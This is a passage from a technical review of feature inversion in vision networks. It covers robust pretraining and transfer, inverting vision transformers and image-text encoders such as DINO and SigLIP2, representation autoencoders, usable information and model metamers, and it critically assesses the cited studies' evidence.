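| 1,600 | 62.1 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| 12,800 | 88.7 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 93.2 |
| All | 95.3 | 96.0 | 95.4 | 95.9 |

Robust pretraining can therefore save a lot of labelling when the new task has few images, but the advantage nearly disappears with the full datasets. On SVHN, a network trained from scratch on all the images reached 96.5%, better than either pretrained network, though it had the advantage of being able to adjust every layer. All six target datasets had low-resolution images, which Salman and colleagues found to favour robust networks.

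Utrera and colleagues also pretrained a network on photographs with random noise added. It transferred better than the ordinary network but worse than the adversarially trained ones. Some of the benefit therefore comes from learning to ignore noise in general.

### Invertible features with less information

*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2021) argues that adversarial training makes features keep less information about the image in one important sense, even though good inversions suggest that they keep more.

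Their measure is Fisher information, which describes how strongly the features respond to small changes in the input, relative to noise in the features. For an input $x$ and noisy features $z$, it is

$$F_{z|x} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x \log p(z \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(z \mid x)^\top\right]$$

Suppose a network has one input $x$ and one feature $z = kx + \text{noise}$, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The Fisher information is then $k^2/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma = 1$ and training lowers $k$ from 10 to 1, the Fisher information falls from 100 to 1, and the typical error in recovering $x$ from $z$ rises from 0.1 to 1. Without noise, $x = z/k$ exactly in both cases, so a feature that has low Fisher information under noise can still be perfectly invertible.

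Terzi and colleagues show that a small worst-case change of size $\varepsilon$ to the input alters the distribution of the features by about $\varepsilon^2\lambda_1/2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the features' sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Keeping the features stable under attack therefore lowers their Fisher information.

This argument has a gap, because adversarial training directly stabilises the class predictions, not the features. The features could remain sensitive in ways that the last layer ignores, and the paper's proof that robust features lead to robust outputs doesn't rule this out. The paper reports measurements of the weights instead of the features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the Fisher information in the weights fell as $\varepsilon$ rose.

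#### Information present and information used

A trained network normally adds no noise to its features, so Terzi and colleagues add noise to its weights to imitate the randomness of training. Weights that matter little to the loss get more noise. They call the information that survives this noise effective information, meaning information that the classifier uses. Other information may remain in the noiseless features, where inversion can recover it.

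A robust network's features can retain enough information to reconstruct an image's background even though its classifier depends on very little of that information. This resolves an apparent conflict with the information bottleneck, the theory that a good classifier's features keep what predicts the label and discard the rest.

To show what the classifier uses, Terzi and colleagues define an effective image:

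$$x_{\text{eff}} = \arg\min_{x'} \|f_{w+n}(x) - f_w(x')\|_2$$

Here $w$ is the network's weights and $n$ is the noise. The method passes the original photograph through the noisy network, then searches for an image that gives the same features in the noiseless one. The noise is meant to obscure details the classifier doesn't rely on.

The definition uses one noisy target, but the paper's algorithm computes the target features without noise and adds fresh noise at every step to the network that processes the reconstruction. The algorithm therefore looks for an image that matches a fixed target under many different noisy networks, so the two versions may produce different images. Effective images are an interesting way to separate information that is used from information that is only present, but the evidence for them is a few examples.

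Noise can also improve an ordinary inversion. When Terzi and colleagues added noise to the weights at the start and kept it fixed, the search took about 200 steps instead of 8,000 and gave much clearer images. Both searches had the same target features, so the poorer images from the standard search were partly due to the search itself.

#### Transfer and distance between tasks

If robust features retain information that the original classifier doesn't use, a new classifier might be able to use it. Terzi and colleagues predicted that this extra information would help most when the new task is very different from the old one. They ordered datasets by earth mover's distance, roughly the least effort needed to turn one collection of images into another. Then they froze the networks' filters and trained a new linear classifier and the normalisation layer just before it.

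| Pretraining dataset | New dataset | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 36.7 | 58.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 55.6 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 50.5 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 88.4 | 66.3 |
| ImageNet | Bird species | 53.6 | 35.9 |

The results fit the prediction. The robust networks did much better on house numbers, and the ordinary ones did better on dog breeds, where the images came from ImageNet.

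For the networks pretrained on ImageNet, however, resolution explains the results just as well as distance does. The robust network did better on all five datasets with images 28 or 32 pixels wide and worse on all six with larger photographs. These networks were trained only at $\varepsilon = 3$, and the results of Salman and colleagues suggest that a lower $\varepsilon$ would have worked better on many of the larger photographs. The networks pretrained on CIFAR are stronger evidence for the effect of distance, because their training images were already 32 pixels wide.

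### Does invertibility explain the better transfer?

Robust ResNet-50s trained at $\varepsilon = 3$ invert well but transfer worse than ordinary ones to most datasets of full-size photographs, which suggests that invertibility is not the main reason for better transfer. For Food and Pets, the best $\varepsilon$ for transfer was less than a fiftieth of that. Terzi and colleagues found that inversion on CIFAR-10 needs a moderate $\varepsilon$. Below the best level, the search for a matching image fails, and above it, the recovered images lose detail.

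This isn't conclusive, because a high $\varepsilon$ also greatly reduces ImageNet accuracy, which could hide a benefit from more complete features. But ordinary networks may not lack the information. Terzi and colleagues also tested retraining the normalisation layers throughout the network, which rescale and shift each channel, while keeping every filter frozen. The robust network's lead in transfer from ImageNet to SVHN fell from 26.4 points to 0.9. The ordinary network's filters could evidently detect nearly everything needed to read house numbers, even though its original features worked poorly with a linear classifier.

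Failed inversions are also poor evidence that an ordinary network's features lack information. Gradient descent can find an image that matches these features but looks nothing like the original, even though a trained decoder can still recover colour and position from them.

Both effects more likely arise because adversarial training makes networks rely on coarse, visible patterns instead of fine detail. An inverted image must then contain those patterns to match the features, and a new classifier can still find them in an enlarged 32-pixel image. Utrera and colleagues found that a robust network also scored higher than an ordinary one on photographs with their finest detail filtered out, 85.3% to 80.7%. On ImageNet photographs repainted with the textures of artworks, the robust network scored 64.2% after fine-tuning and the ordinary one 36.1%.

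Salman and colleagues call the reason for the better transfer an open problem. Future work could train a decoder for each of their networks and compare its reconstruction error with transfer accuracy at every level of $\varepsilon$. If reconstruction improved as $\varepsilon$ increased but transfer improved only on low-resolution images, the coarse patterns would be the better explanation. The same comparison would be useful for self-supervised networks, but their adversarial training would need a different attack because they have no class labels to target.

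## Inverting vision transformers and image-text encoders

Most of the networks discussed so far are ResNets, but many current systems use vision transformers. A transformer has several kinds of features to invert, and they can retain different information about the same image.

### Summary token, patch tokens and keys

A transformer computes a vector, called a patch token, for each patch of an image. A base-size transformer has 196 patch tokens for a 224 × 224 image, each with 768 numbers. Many transformers also have a summary token, a vector that doesn't belong to any patch. It starts out identical for every image and takes in information from the patches layer by layer. Classifiers often use it to represent the whole image, but it has only 0.5% as many numbers as the patch tokens together, so it can hold much less detail.

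The tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from every token. Token $i$ then takes in a weighted average of all the values, where the weight on token $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. A patch's key therefore affects which other tokens draw on that patch. The network computes keys from the image like any other features, so a researcher can invert them too.

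### The summary token and the keys in DINO

In *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer*, Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2022) inverted a vision transformer trained with DINO. They wrote that nobody had yet used inversion to understand vision transformers' features. They wanted to give the objects in one photograph the appearance of those in another, so they needed separate representations of a scene's structure and its appearance, such as its colours and textures.

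For appearance, they took the summary token's value at several layers and searched for an image that gave the same value. The follow-up paper, *Disentangling Structure and Appearance in ViT Feature Space* (2023), reports that the token gradually accumulates appearance information from the shallow layers to the deep ones, whereas reconstructions from a convolutional network usually lose detail with depth. The difference arises because the summary token starts with no information about the image and collects it from the patches.

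The keys recorded structure, but they also recorded appearance. To remove the appearance, Tumanyan and colleagues used the similarity between each pair of keys instead of the keys themselves:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{k_i \cdot k_j}{\|k_i\|\,\|k_j\|}$$

Comparing every pair of 196 patches gives 19,110 similarities. Plots of the main ways these similarities varied across an image separated objects and their parts but left out surface patterns such as a zebra's stripes.

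Similarities between keys can drop appearance because they measure only how patches relate to one another. If changing the colours of a photograph applied the same rotation $R$ to every key, all the similarities would stay the same, since $(Rk_i) \cdot (Rk_j) = k_i \cdot k_j$. This doesn't explain why the stripes disappear, because they differ from patch to patch within one photograph. They can disappear only if the keys for different parts of the zebra's coat are already similar.

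Inverting summary tokens can also expose private data. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) recovered recognisable training photographs from small classifiers built on the features of frozen encoders such as DINO and CLIP. These photographs came from the classifiers' own training sets, whereas Meehan and colleagues found memorisation in the self-supervised networks themselves.

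Oz and colleagues used the deep image prior and got the best inversions from DINO and from a vision transformer trained with labels. DINOv2 was harder to invert, and this method worked so badly on CLIP that they replaced it with a diffusion-based generator. These differences don't show that CLIP or DINOv2 keeps less of the image, because the search for a matching image can fail, as it often did for Onoo and colleagues on CLIP.

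### Inverting one stage at a time

A trained decoder avoids the search, but inverting several layers usually requires a separate decoder for each. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*. They divided a network into stages and trained a small inverse module $g_j$ to recover each stage's input $x_{j-1}$ from its output $x_j$:

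$$\min_{g_j} \; \mathbb{E}\,\|x_{j-1} - g_j(x_j)\|^2$$

Reconstructing an image from the third stage involves applying the modules in reverse order, as $g_1(g_2(g_3(x_3)))$. If a network has $p$ weights in $n$ equal stages and each decoder is as large as the part it inverts, separate decoders need $p(n+1)/2$ weights in total, while the modules need $p$. For DETR, a detector that places a transformer on top of a ResNet-50, using modules instead of separate decoders reduced the total from 358 million weights to 96 million.

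The table compares a single decoder with a chain of modules for three transformer classifiers. DeiT III has the same architecture as the standard vision transformer (ViT) but is trained differently, and Swin merges neighbouring patches as it gets deeper. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns give classification accuracy on the reconstructions.

| Network and stage | Squared error, single decoder | Squared error, chain | Accuracy, single decoder | Accuracy, chain |
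|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, final output | 0.0075 | 0.0094 | 60% | 60% |
| DeiT III, final output | 0.0048 | 0.0112 | 67% | 67% |
| Swin, third stage | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 49% | 66% |
| Swin, fourth stage | 0.0178 | 0.0291 | 17% | 46% |

The single decoder reconstructed pixels at least as accurately as the chain at every stage, but on Swin's later stages the chain's images were easier to classify. Rathjens and colleagues explain that a single decoder fills in missing content with a greyish average, while a chain has to produce plausible features at each step, which then turn into plausible objects.

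The chain's higher accuracy is weak evidence that Swin's last stage retains detail. That stage contains the object's class, since the network uses it to predict the class. An inverse module could therefore generate a typical member of the class without recovering anything specific to the photograph.

#### Recoloured objects

Rathjens and colleagues also recoloured objects in COCO photographs and inverted the features at each stage. In ViT, the new colours remained visible in every reconstruction. In DETR, they were visible after the ResNet but faded in the transformer's encoder, and the decoder's reconstructions showed the objects in their usual colours. For example, a green stop sign became red and a grey giraffe became yellow.

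The reconstructions suggested that recolouring would affect ViT more than DETR, so they tested both networks on recoloured photographs. ViT's accuracy fell, while DETR detected objects as well as before. This is a good use of inversion, because the pictures led to a prediction that could have turned out wrong. (It doesn't show why the two networks differ, since they had different tasks, training data and early layers.)

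The inverse modules could have supplied the stop sign's red from their training photographs, so it doesn't show that DETR stores the colour. Reconstructions from DETR's final predictions show how much the modules can add. One version received only a bounding box and the most likely class for each detected object. For a photograph of a horse, it drew a dark, person-like shape beside the animal, where reconstructions from earlier stages showed nothing.

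### SigLIP and SigLIP2

Image-text encoders like CLIP learn to match pictures with captions, which may not require much detail. An encoder doesn't need to record the pattern on a sofa to match a picture with the caption "a dog on a sofa". These encoders also supply the image features for many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *MIMIC* (Jain and Stergiou, 2025) extends inversion to the internal features of vision-language models.

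Allakhverdov and colleagues compared SigLIP and SigLIP2 to study how the training task affects what an image-text encoder keeps. SigLIP is a version of CLIP that computes its loss separately for each pairing of an image and a caption. SigLIP2 has the same architecture but is also trained to write captions, fill in hidden parts of an image, and match its own features across versions of an image (self-distillation). Filling in hidden parts, in particular, should encourage features that keep local detail.

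They trained a separate decoder, which they call a reconstructor, for each encoder:

1. Run a photograph through the frozen encoder and take the patch tokens from its last layer.
2. Scale each token to a length of 1.
3. Pass the tokens through four transformer blocks, then through upsampling layers and residual blocks that enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
4. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to lower the squared pixel error.

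Allakhverdov and colleagues trained each reconstructor on 115,000 COCO photographs for 40 epochs, which took 6 to 24 hours on three GPUs, and used another 4,000 photographs for validation. The input images were 224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels wide, which gave grids of 14 × 14, 16 × 16, 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 tokens.

To score a reconstruction, they passed it and the original photograph through a separate encoder and measured the cosine similarity of the two outputs. They repeated the scoring with two encoders, a large CLIP model and a large SigLIP2 model. With both, reconstructions from SigLIP2 features scored significantly higher at every resolution.

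#### The size of the difference

The paper plots the average scores and gives p-values from two significance tests. A p-value measures how surprising the result would be if the encoders were equally good, so it can be tiny even when the difference is small. But the p-values from one of the tests, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can be used to estimate roughly how consistent the difference is. The test ranks the photographs by the gap between the two encoders' scores, then compares the total rank of the photographs that favour each encoder. For the paper's sample of 1,000 photographs, a normal approximation converts these p-values into the shares of the total rank shown in the table, where 50% would mean no difference.

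| Input width | p-value, CLIP as judge | Rank share for SigLIP2 | p-value, SigLIP2 as judge | Rank share for SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 84% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹³ | 91% |
| 256 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹²³ | 93% | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰³ | 89% |
| 384 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸² | 85% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 60% |
| 512 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹¹ | 91% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 81% |

SigLIP2 has a large and consistent lead in seven of the eight comparisons. At 384 pixels, the SigLIP2 judge found a much smaller difference than the CLIP judge did. (The second test, a bootstrap, gave values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ in most cases. With 100,000 resamples, simply counting the contrary cases can't establish anything much below 10⁻⁵.)

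#### Other possible causes

Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute SigLIP2's lead to its additional training tasks, but its training data also differed. SigLIP learned from the English part of a collection called WebLI, and SigLIP2 from a multilingual selection. Even if the data made no difference, SigLIP2 added several tasks at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. Finding out which ones did would require training encoders on identical data and adding one task at a time.

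The reconstructor also discards the length of every token vector. Allakhverdov and colleagues did this to suppress the extreme values common in CLIP-style features. If SigLIP stored more image information in its token lengths than SigLIP2 did, discarding them would put SigLIP at an unfair disadvantage.

This probably matters little, because the length is only one number per token, and many transformers largely fix it anyway. Layer normalisation gives the entries of a vector a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so every vector of 768 entries has a length of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ before a learned adjustment to each entry. *Learning on the Manifold* (2026) describes the features of both SigLIP and MAE as lying on a hypersphere, where all vectors have the same length. It attributes this to layer normalisation in MAE and to the training loss in SigLIP. But SigLIP's loss uses one vector for the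 whole image, so it doesn't directly fix the lengths of the patch tokens.

Experiments with DINO also suggest that the length of the summary token's vector contributes little to reconstruction. Oz and colleagues found that matching only the vector's direction gave images of about the same quality as matching the whole vector. Retraining the SigLIP reconstructors on unscaled tokens would show whether length matters for them.

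The judges are a more serious limitation because both are image-text encoders. If such encoders respond weakly to details that captions leave out, they can't measure well whether a reconstruction preserved those details. A reconstruction with the right objects but the wrong sofa pattern could score almost as well as a perfect one. Bias in the SigLIP2 judge towards SigLIP2's reconstructions seems a smaller concern, since the CLIP judge favoured them more strongly at three of the four resolutions.

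The scores therefore support the narrower claim that SigLIP2's features allow reconstructions with more of the content image-text encoders detect. Pixel error would be a useful second measure, and the reconstructors already compute it during training.

### Ranking other encoders

Allakhverdov and colleagues trained reconstructors for several other transformers, all with patches 14 or 16 pixels wide. The last column of the table shows the number of values in the features divided by the number in the image.

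| Encoder | Training task | Input width | Feature values per image value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CLIP-style encoders | Matching images with captions | 224 | 1.0 |
| InternViT, two versions | Matching images with captions, alignment with a language model, distillation | 448 | 1.7 |
| SigLIP2, largest input | Captions, self-distillation, filling in hidden parts | 512 | 1.0 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation, filling in hidden parts | 518 | 1.3 |
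| SAM | Outlining objects that a user points to | 1,024 | 1.0 |

*Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, published in 2026, concludes that encoders with larger inputs, such as InternViT, SigLIP2 and SAM, gave better reconstructions. It also concludes that encoders trained on image-based tasks gave better reconstructions than those trained only to match captions. An earlier version of the paper reached the same conclusions.

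The effects of caption matching and input size are hard to separate in this comparison because all five CLIP-style encoders had the smallest input, while DINOv2 and SAM, which were not trained to match captions, had the two largest. InternViT also had more feature values per pixel.

Larger inputs could score better for reasons unrelated to what the encoder learned. COCO photographs are at most 640 pixels on their longer side, so SAM receives an enlarged picture in which neighbouring pixels are very similar and each patch contains less detail. The judges then shrink the reconstruction. The SigLIP2 judge takes images 256 pixels wide, so each of its input pixels combines about 16 pixels of SAM's reconstruction, and small errors can cancel out. A reconstruction from a CLIP-style encoder with a 224-pixel input does not get this benefit.

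Comparing encoders only at the same input size would remove most of this problem. The comparison between SigLIP and SigLIP2 already does this, so it is better evidence than the general ranking.

### Swapping colours in the features

Reconstructions alone can't show whether a colour came from the features or the reconstructor. Allakhverdov and colleagues therefore changed the features directly, looking for an operation on SigLIP2's tokens that would have the same effect as swapping the photograph's red and blue channels.

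They assumed that one matrix $Q$ could do this for every token in every photograph. If $f_k$ is the token at position $k$ and $f^*_k$ is the corresponding token after the colour swap, then

$$f^*_k \approx Q f_k, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \qquad QQ = I$$

The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ means that $Q$ preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The condition $QQ = I$ means that applying $Q$ twice restores the original features, just as swapping red and blue twice restores the original picture.

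Together, the two conditions imply that $Q$ leaves some directions in feature space unchanged and reverses all the directions perpendicular to them. Swapping red and blue does the same to the colours of a pixel. For an orange pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 40, the swap doesn't change the green value or the sum of red and blue, 240, but it changes red minus blue from 160 to −160. The pixel becomes blue, with values 40, 120 and 200. If SigLIP2 encodes the difference between red and blue along certain directions, $Q$ only has to reverse those.

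Allakhverdov and colleagues found $Q$ in four steps:

1. Take 1,024 COCO photographs and make a copy of each with red and blue exchanged.
2. Run both versions through SigLIP2 and pair the tokens at each position.
3. Find the matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$ that minimises the total squared distance between $Qf_k$ and $f^*_k$. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem and has an exact solution.
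4. Replace this matrix with a nearby one that also satisfies $QQ = I$.

They then applied $Q$ to the tokens of new photographs and passed the results to the reconstructor. The pictures looked almost identical to reconstructions of photographs whose colours they had swapped in the usual way.

Requiring $QQ = I$ could have forced this structure on the features, so they also fitted one matrix with only the first condition and another with neither. The eigenvalues of both matrices, which describe how much a matrix stretches or reverses particular directions, still clustered near 1 and −1, so both matrices came close to leaving each direction unchanged or reversing it. The matrix fitted with neither condition is the best evidence, because nothing in its definition required this.

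The experiment is much stronger evidence than an ordinary reconstruction that SigLIP2 retains colour. If SigLIP2 ignored colour, the original and colour-swapped photographs would have the same tokens, $Q$ would leave those tokens unchanged, and the reconstructed colours wouldn't swap. $Q$ was also found without using the reconstructor.

However, the evidence that $Q$ works well is mainly pictures. A simple score would be the distance between $Qf_k$ and $f^*_k$ divided by the distance between $f_k$ and $f^*_k$. It would be 0 for a perfect swap and 1 if $Q$ were no better than leaving the token alone. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* instead uses a vision-language model to check the reconstructions. This check confirmed that swaps in feature space changed the colours recognisably.

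The result may also help explain the similarities between DINO's keys. Because $Q$ preserves angles, applying it to every token leaves the similarities between tokens unchanged. If DINO's keys behave like SigLIP2's tokens, comparing keys with one another would remove this kind of colour information. This remains a guess, because the two studies used different encoders and features.

#### Dimming blue and adding colour

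Allakhverdov and colleagues used the same approach to weaken the blue channel. Repeating this operation eventually removes all blue, so it isn't reversible in the same way. They predicted that the matrix would leave some directions unchanged and shrink the others, and its eigenvalues matched this prediction. After 12 applications, the reconstructions looked much like photographs with no blue.

They also fitted a matrix that turns the tokens of a greyscale photograph into those of the colour original. It worked well for skin, grass, trees and sky, whose colours are easy to guess. The greyscale photograph contains no colour, so the matrix must have learned which colours usually go with which content. So a correct colour in one of these pictures is no evidence that the input features contained it.

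### Representation autoencoders

Research on image generation has recently produced much more capable decoders for frozen encoders. Many image generators work on a compact code instead of pixels, and an autoencoder trained for reconstruction converts between the two. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced that autoencoder's encoder with a frozen pretrained one and trained only a transformer decoder, calling the result a representation autoencoder.

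Zheng and colleagues measured reconstruction quality by rFID, the FID between a set of reconstructions and their originals (lower is better). With base-size encoders, the score was 0.16 for MAE, 0.49 for DINOv2 and 0.53 for SigLIP2. All three did better than SD-VAE, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, even though they were not adjusted for reconstruction.

MAE's features allowed the best reconstructions, as one might expect, because MAE is trained to predict the pixels of hidden patches. But they are less useful for classification, with a linear-probe accuracy of 68.0% on ImageNet compared with 79.1% for SigLIP2.

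Making the networks larger hardly changed the scores. With DINOv2, enlarging the decoder from "L" to "XL" improved rFID only from 0.50 to 0.49. Replacing the base-size encoder with a larger DINOv2 worsened rFID slightly, to 0.52.

#### What a low rFID leaves out

Like other FID scores, rFID compares two sets of images, so it doesn't measure how closely each reconstruction matches its original. If a decoder returned a perfect copy of the wrong photograph every time, but used each photograph exactly once, the two sets would be identical and the rFID would be 0. A real decoder is unlikely to do this, but it could replace one dog's fur with equally realistic fur and its rFID would barely worsen.

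The scores are therefore compatible with the poor colour and fine detail that *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* found in reconstructions from DINOv3. They show that frozen features contain enough information for realistic pictures with similar overall statistics. Measuring how much specific detail survives requires comparing each reconstruction with its original.

#### Detail in earlier layers

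Some detail missing from the last layer is still present in earlier ones. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) improved reconstruction by combining features from the last several layers of a frozen encoder instead of using only the final layer. It concludes that the encoders themselves contain the low-level detail needed for reconstruction.

Inverting only the last layer can therefore underestimate what an encoder computes about an image. Allakhverdov and colleagues compared SigLIP with SigLIP2 using only final-layer tokens. SigLIP might have as much detail as SigLIP2 in its middle layers and lose it later. If so, someone reusing SigLIP could get that detail by taking features from a middle layer.

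*Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) is better designed to locate lost detail. It decodes images from a frozen DINOv3's features, using all 23 candidate layers together, seven of them, or layer 11 alone. Besides rFID, it reports pixel error, structural similarity and LPIPS, which compare each reconstruction with its original.

How a decoder is trained also affects how much detail it can recover. The baseline decoders in that paper are trained with random noise added to the features, following the earlier method, while decoders trained with the paper's new method, FuseReg, are trained without it. Training with noise makes a decoder ignore small differences between features. If an encoder represents a faint texture only through such differences, a decoder trained with noise may leave the texture out even though the features contain it.

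## What a reconstruction can and cannot show

Researchers who invert features often conclude that a network retains colour, position or some other property. That conclusion can mean four different things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim about colour | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The features contain it in principle | Images that differ only in colour have different features |
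| A given method can recover it | The method gets the colour right on new images, including ones with unusual colours |
| The network's later layers use it | Changing the colour information in the features changes the network's output |
| It helps with the new task | Removing the colour information lowers accuracy on that task |

A reconstruction is direct evidence only that a method can recover a property from the features. Whether the network uses that property and whether it helps with a given task are separate questions. Rathjens and colleagues could see an object's altered colour in reconstructions from the early stages of DETR, but DETR detected the recoloured objects as well as before. Zini and colleagues found that adding features from a more colour-sensitive network helped a lot with textures but hardly at all with flowers.

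### Why presence means so little

If a deterministic network gives every image different features, it is invertible, and in principle its features contain everything about the image. Terzi and colleagues note that the Shannon information between image and features is then infinite. For digital images, which have a limited number of possible pixel values, it is finite and equals the information in the images themselves. In both cases it is the same for every invertible network, so it can't show that one network keeps more than another.

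Real networks come close to this on any dataset. ResNet-50's pooled vector has 2,048 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at the usual 32-bit precision, while 21 bits are enough to give each of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs a unique ID. Apart from duplicates, every photograph almost certainly has its own vector, so a lookup table could turn any of these vectors back into the right photograph.

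A variation on the two-pixel example shows how little this can be worth. Suppose that the pixels $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the feature is

$$f(a,b) = a + \frac{b}{1000}$$

Only the image $(8,2)$ has the feature 8.002, so anyone who knows the rule can read off both pixels. But pixel descent from $(0,0)$ changes the first pixel, $a$, a thousand times as fast as the second, $b$. It ends at about $(8.002, 0.008)$, which matches the feature but gets $b$ wrong. A linear probe does no better, since it can explain only about a millionth of the variance in $b$ if the two pixels vary independently with equal variance.

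### Usable information

A more useful question is how much a particular kind of reader can get from the features. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. They start with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about a property $Y$ after seeing the features $h$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

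$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g[h](Y)\right]$$

Here $g[h](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor $g$ gives to the correct answer. The usable information is the amount by which seeing the features lowers this loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without the features. The family must include predictors that ignore the features, so the result is never negative.

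Suppose half of a set of photographs are grey and the rest are in colour. Without the features, the uncertainty about whether a photograph is grey is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the remaining uncertainty is 0.15 bits, so the usable information for linear probes is 0.85 bits. If the best small neural network gives it 99%, the usable information for such networks is 0.99 bits. The features are the same, so an amount of usable information is meaningless unless the family of probes is named.

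When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon information. Xu and colleagues also show that linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread give the variance explained by linear regression. The same algebra works for a neural decoder trained on squared error:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2 - \min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-g(h)\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average image. A decoder's improvement over always guessing the average image therefore measures usable information about pixels. Any decoder that someone has actually trained gives a lower bound, because a better one may exist in the same family.

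Usable information, unlike Shannon information, can increase with computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no Shannon information for someone with unlimited computing power, but it makes the message much more useful to an ordinary reader. Similarly, a deep layer can contain more usable information about an object's class than the pixels, even though it can't contain more Shannon information.

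Researchers still use the measure outside vision. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single inputs, which is negative when the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input. That version could help find photographs on which a probe goes wrong.

### How the prior changes the result

A reconstruction can contain detail that comes from the image prior. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, measured how much this affects the conclusions. For each of 100 target photographs per network, they started from random noise and searched for an image whose features just before the final classification layer matched the target's. They then measured whether the result looked more like the target or the starting noise.

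They ran the search with three settings of the regulariser, a penalty added to the feature distance. The first had no penalty. The second favoured smooth, natural-looking images, using total variation and similar methods. The third pushed the image away from the target in LPIPS distance while still matching the target's features. The table shows the percentage of results that were closer to the target, averaged over four versions of LPIPS.

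| Network | No penalty | Natural-looking | Pushed away from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ordinary | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, robust | 51 | 46 | 14 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust | 63 | 79 | 0 |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10, robust | 0 | 41 | 1 |

The robust VGG16 looks no better than an ordinary network without a penalty for unnatural images, but seems to retain a good deal with one. The low scores in the last column are less surprising given that the search was maximising the same kind of distance that determined the score. Nanda and colleagues also surveyed people, but only about images made without a penalty.

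Researchers who asked whether a network ignores the same differences between images as people do recommend inverting without a regulariser when comparing networks. There is good reason to use a prior when studying what features record about photographs, because most images that match the features aren't photographs. It is safer to try several priors, since a detail that appears with total variation, the deep image prior and a trained decoder is more likely to come from the features than one that appears with only one.

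Unfamiliar images are another check. If a decoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructs a blue banana as blue, the colour probably came from the representation, not from the decoder's training. A failure is harder to interpret, because the inversion method may have caused it. Nanda and colleagues found that the penalty for unnatural images, which removes the fine detail that noise consists of, prevented good reconstructions of random noise. Bordes and colleagues had a similar problem with street-scene maps.

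### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated images without the prior and asked people to judge them in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In human vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person. A model metamer is an image whose features at some layer of a network nearly match those of a given photograph, so it is an approximate pre-image.

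The experiment worked like this:

1. Take 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 familiar categories such as dogs, chairs and aeroplanes.
2. For each photograph and layer, start from noise and adjust the pixels for 24,000 steps until the features match.
3. Show a participant a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, followed by 0.3 seconds of visual noise.
4. Ask the participant to choose one of 16 icons.

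Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the original. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people got 88.8% right on unaltered photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

For all ten standard vision networks, people easily recognised metamers from the early layers, but recognition fell with depth and was close to chance at the last layers. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, though the networks still classified them correctly. Training on much larger datasets or on images with altered textures didn't eliminate this decline in recognition.

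#### Self-supervised networks

Feather and colleagues also tested SimCLR, MoCo-v2 and BYOL, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, and IPCL, a self-supervised network based on AlexNet. At intermediate layers, some of these networks had more recognisable metamers than the supervised networks did, but recognition again fell close to chance by the final layers, so labels are not the cause of the drop. The drop is notable because self-supervised training explicitly teaches a network to ignore certain changes to an image, most of which people also ignore.

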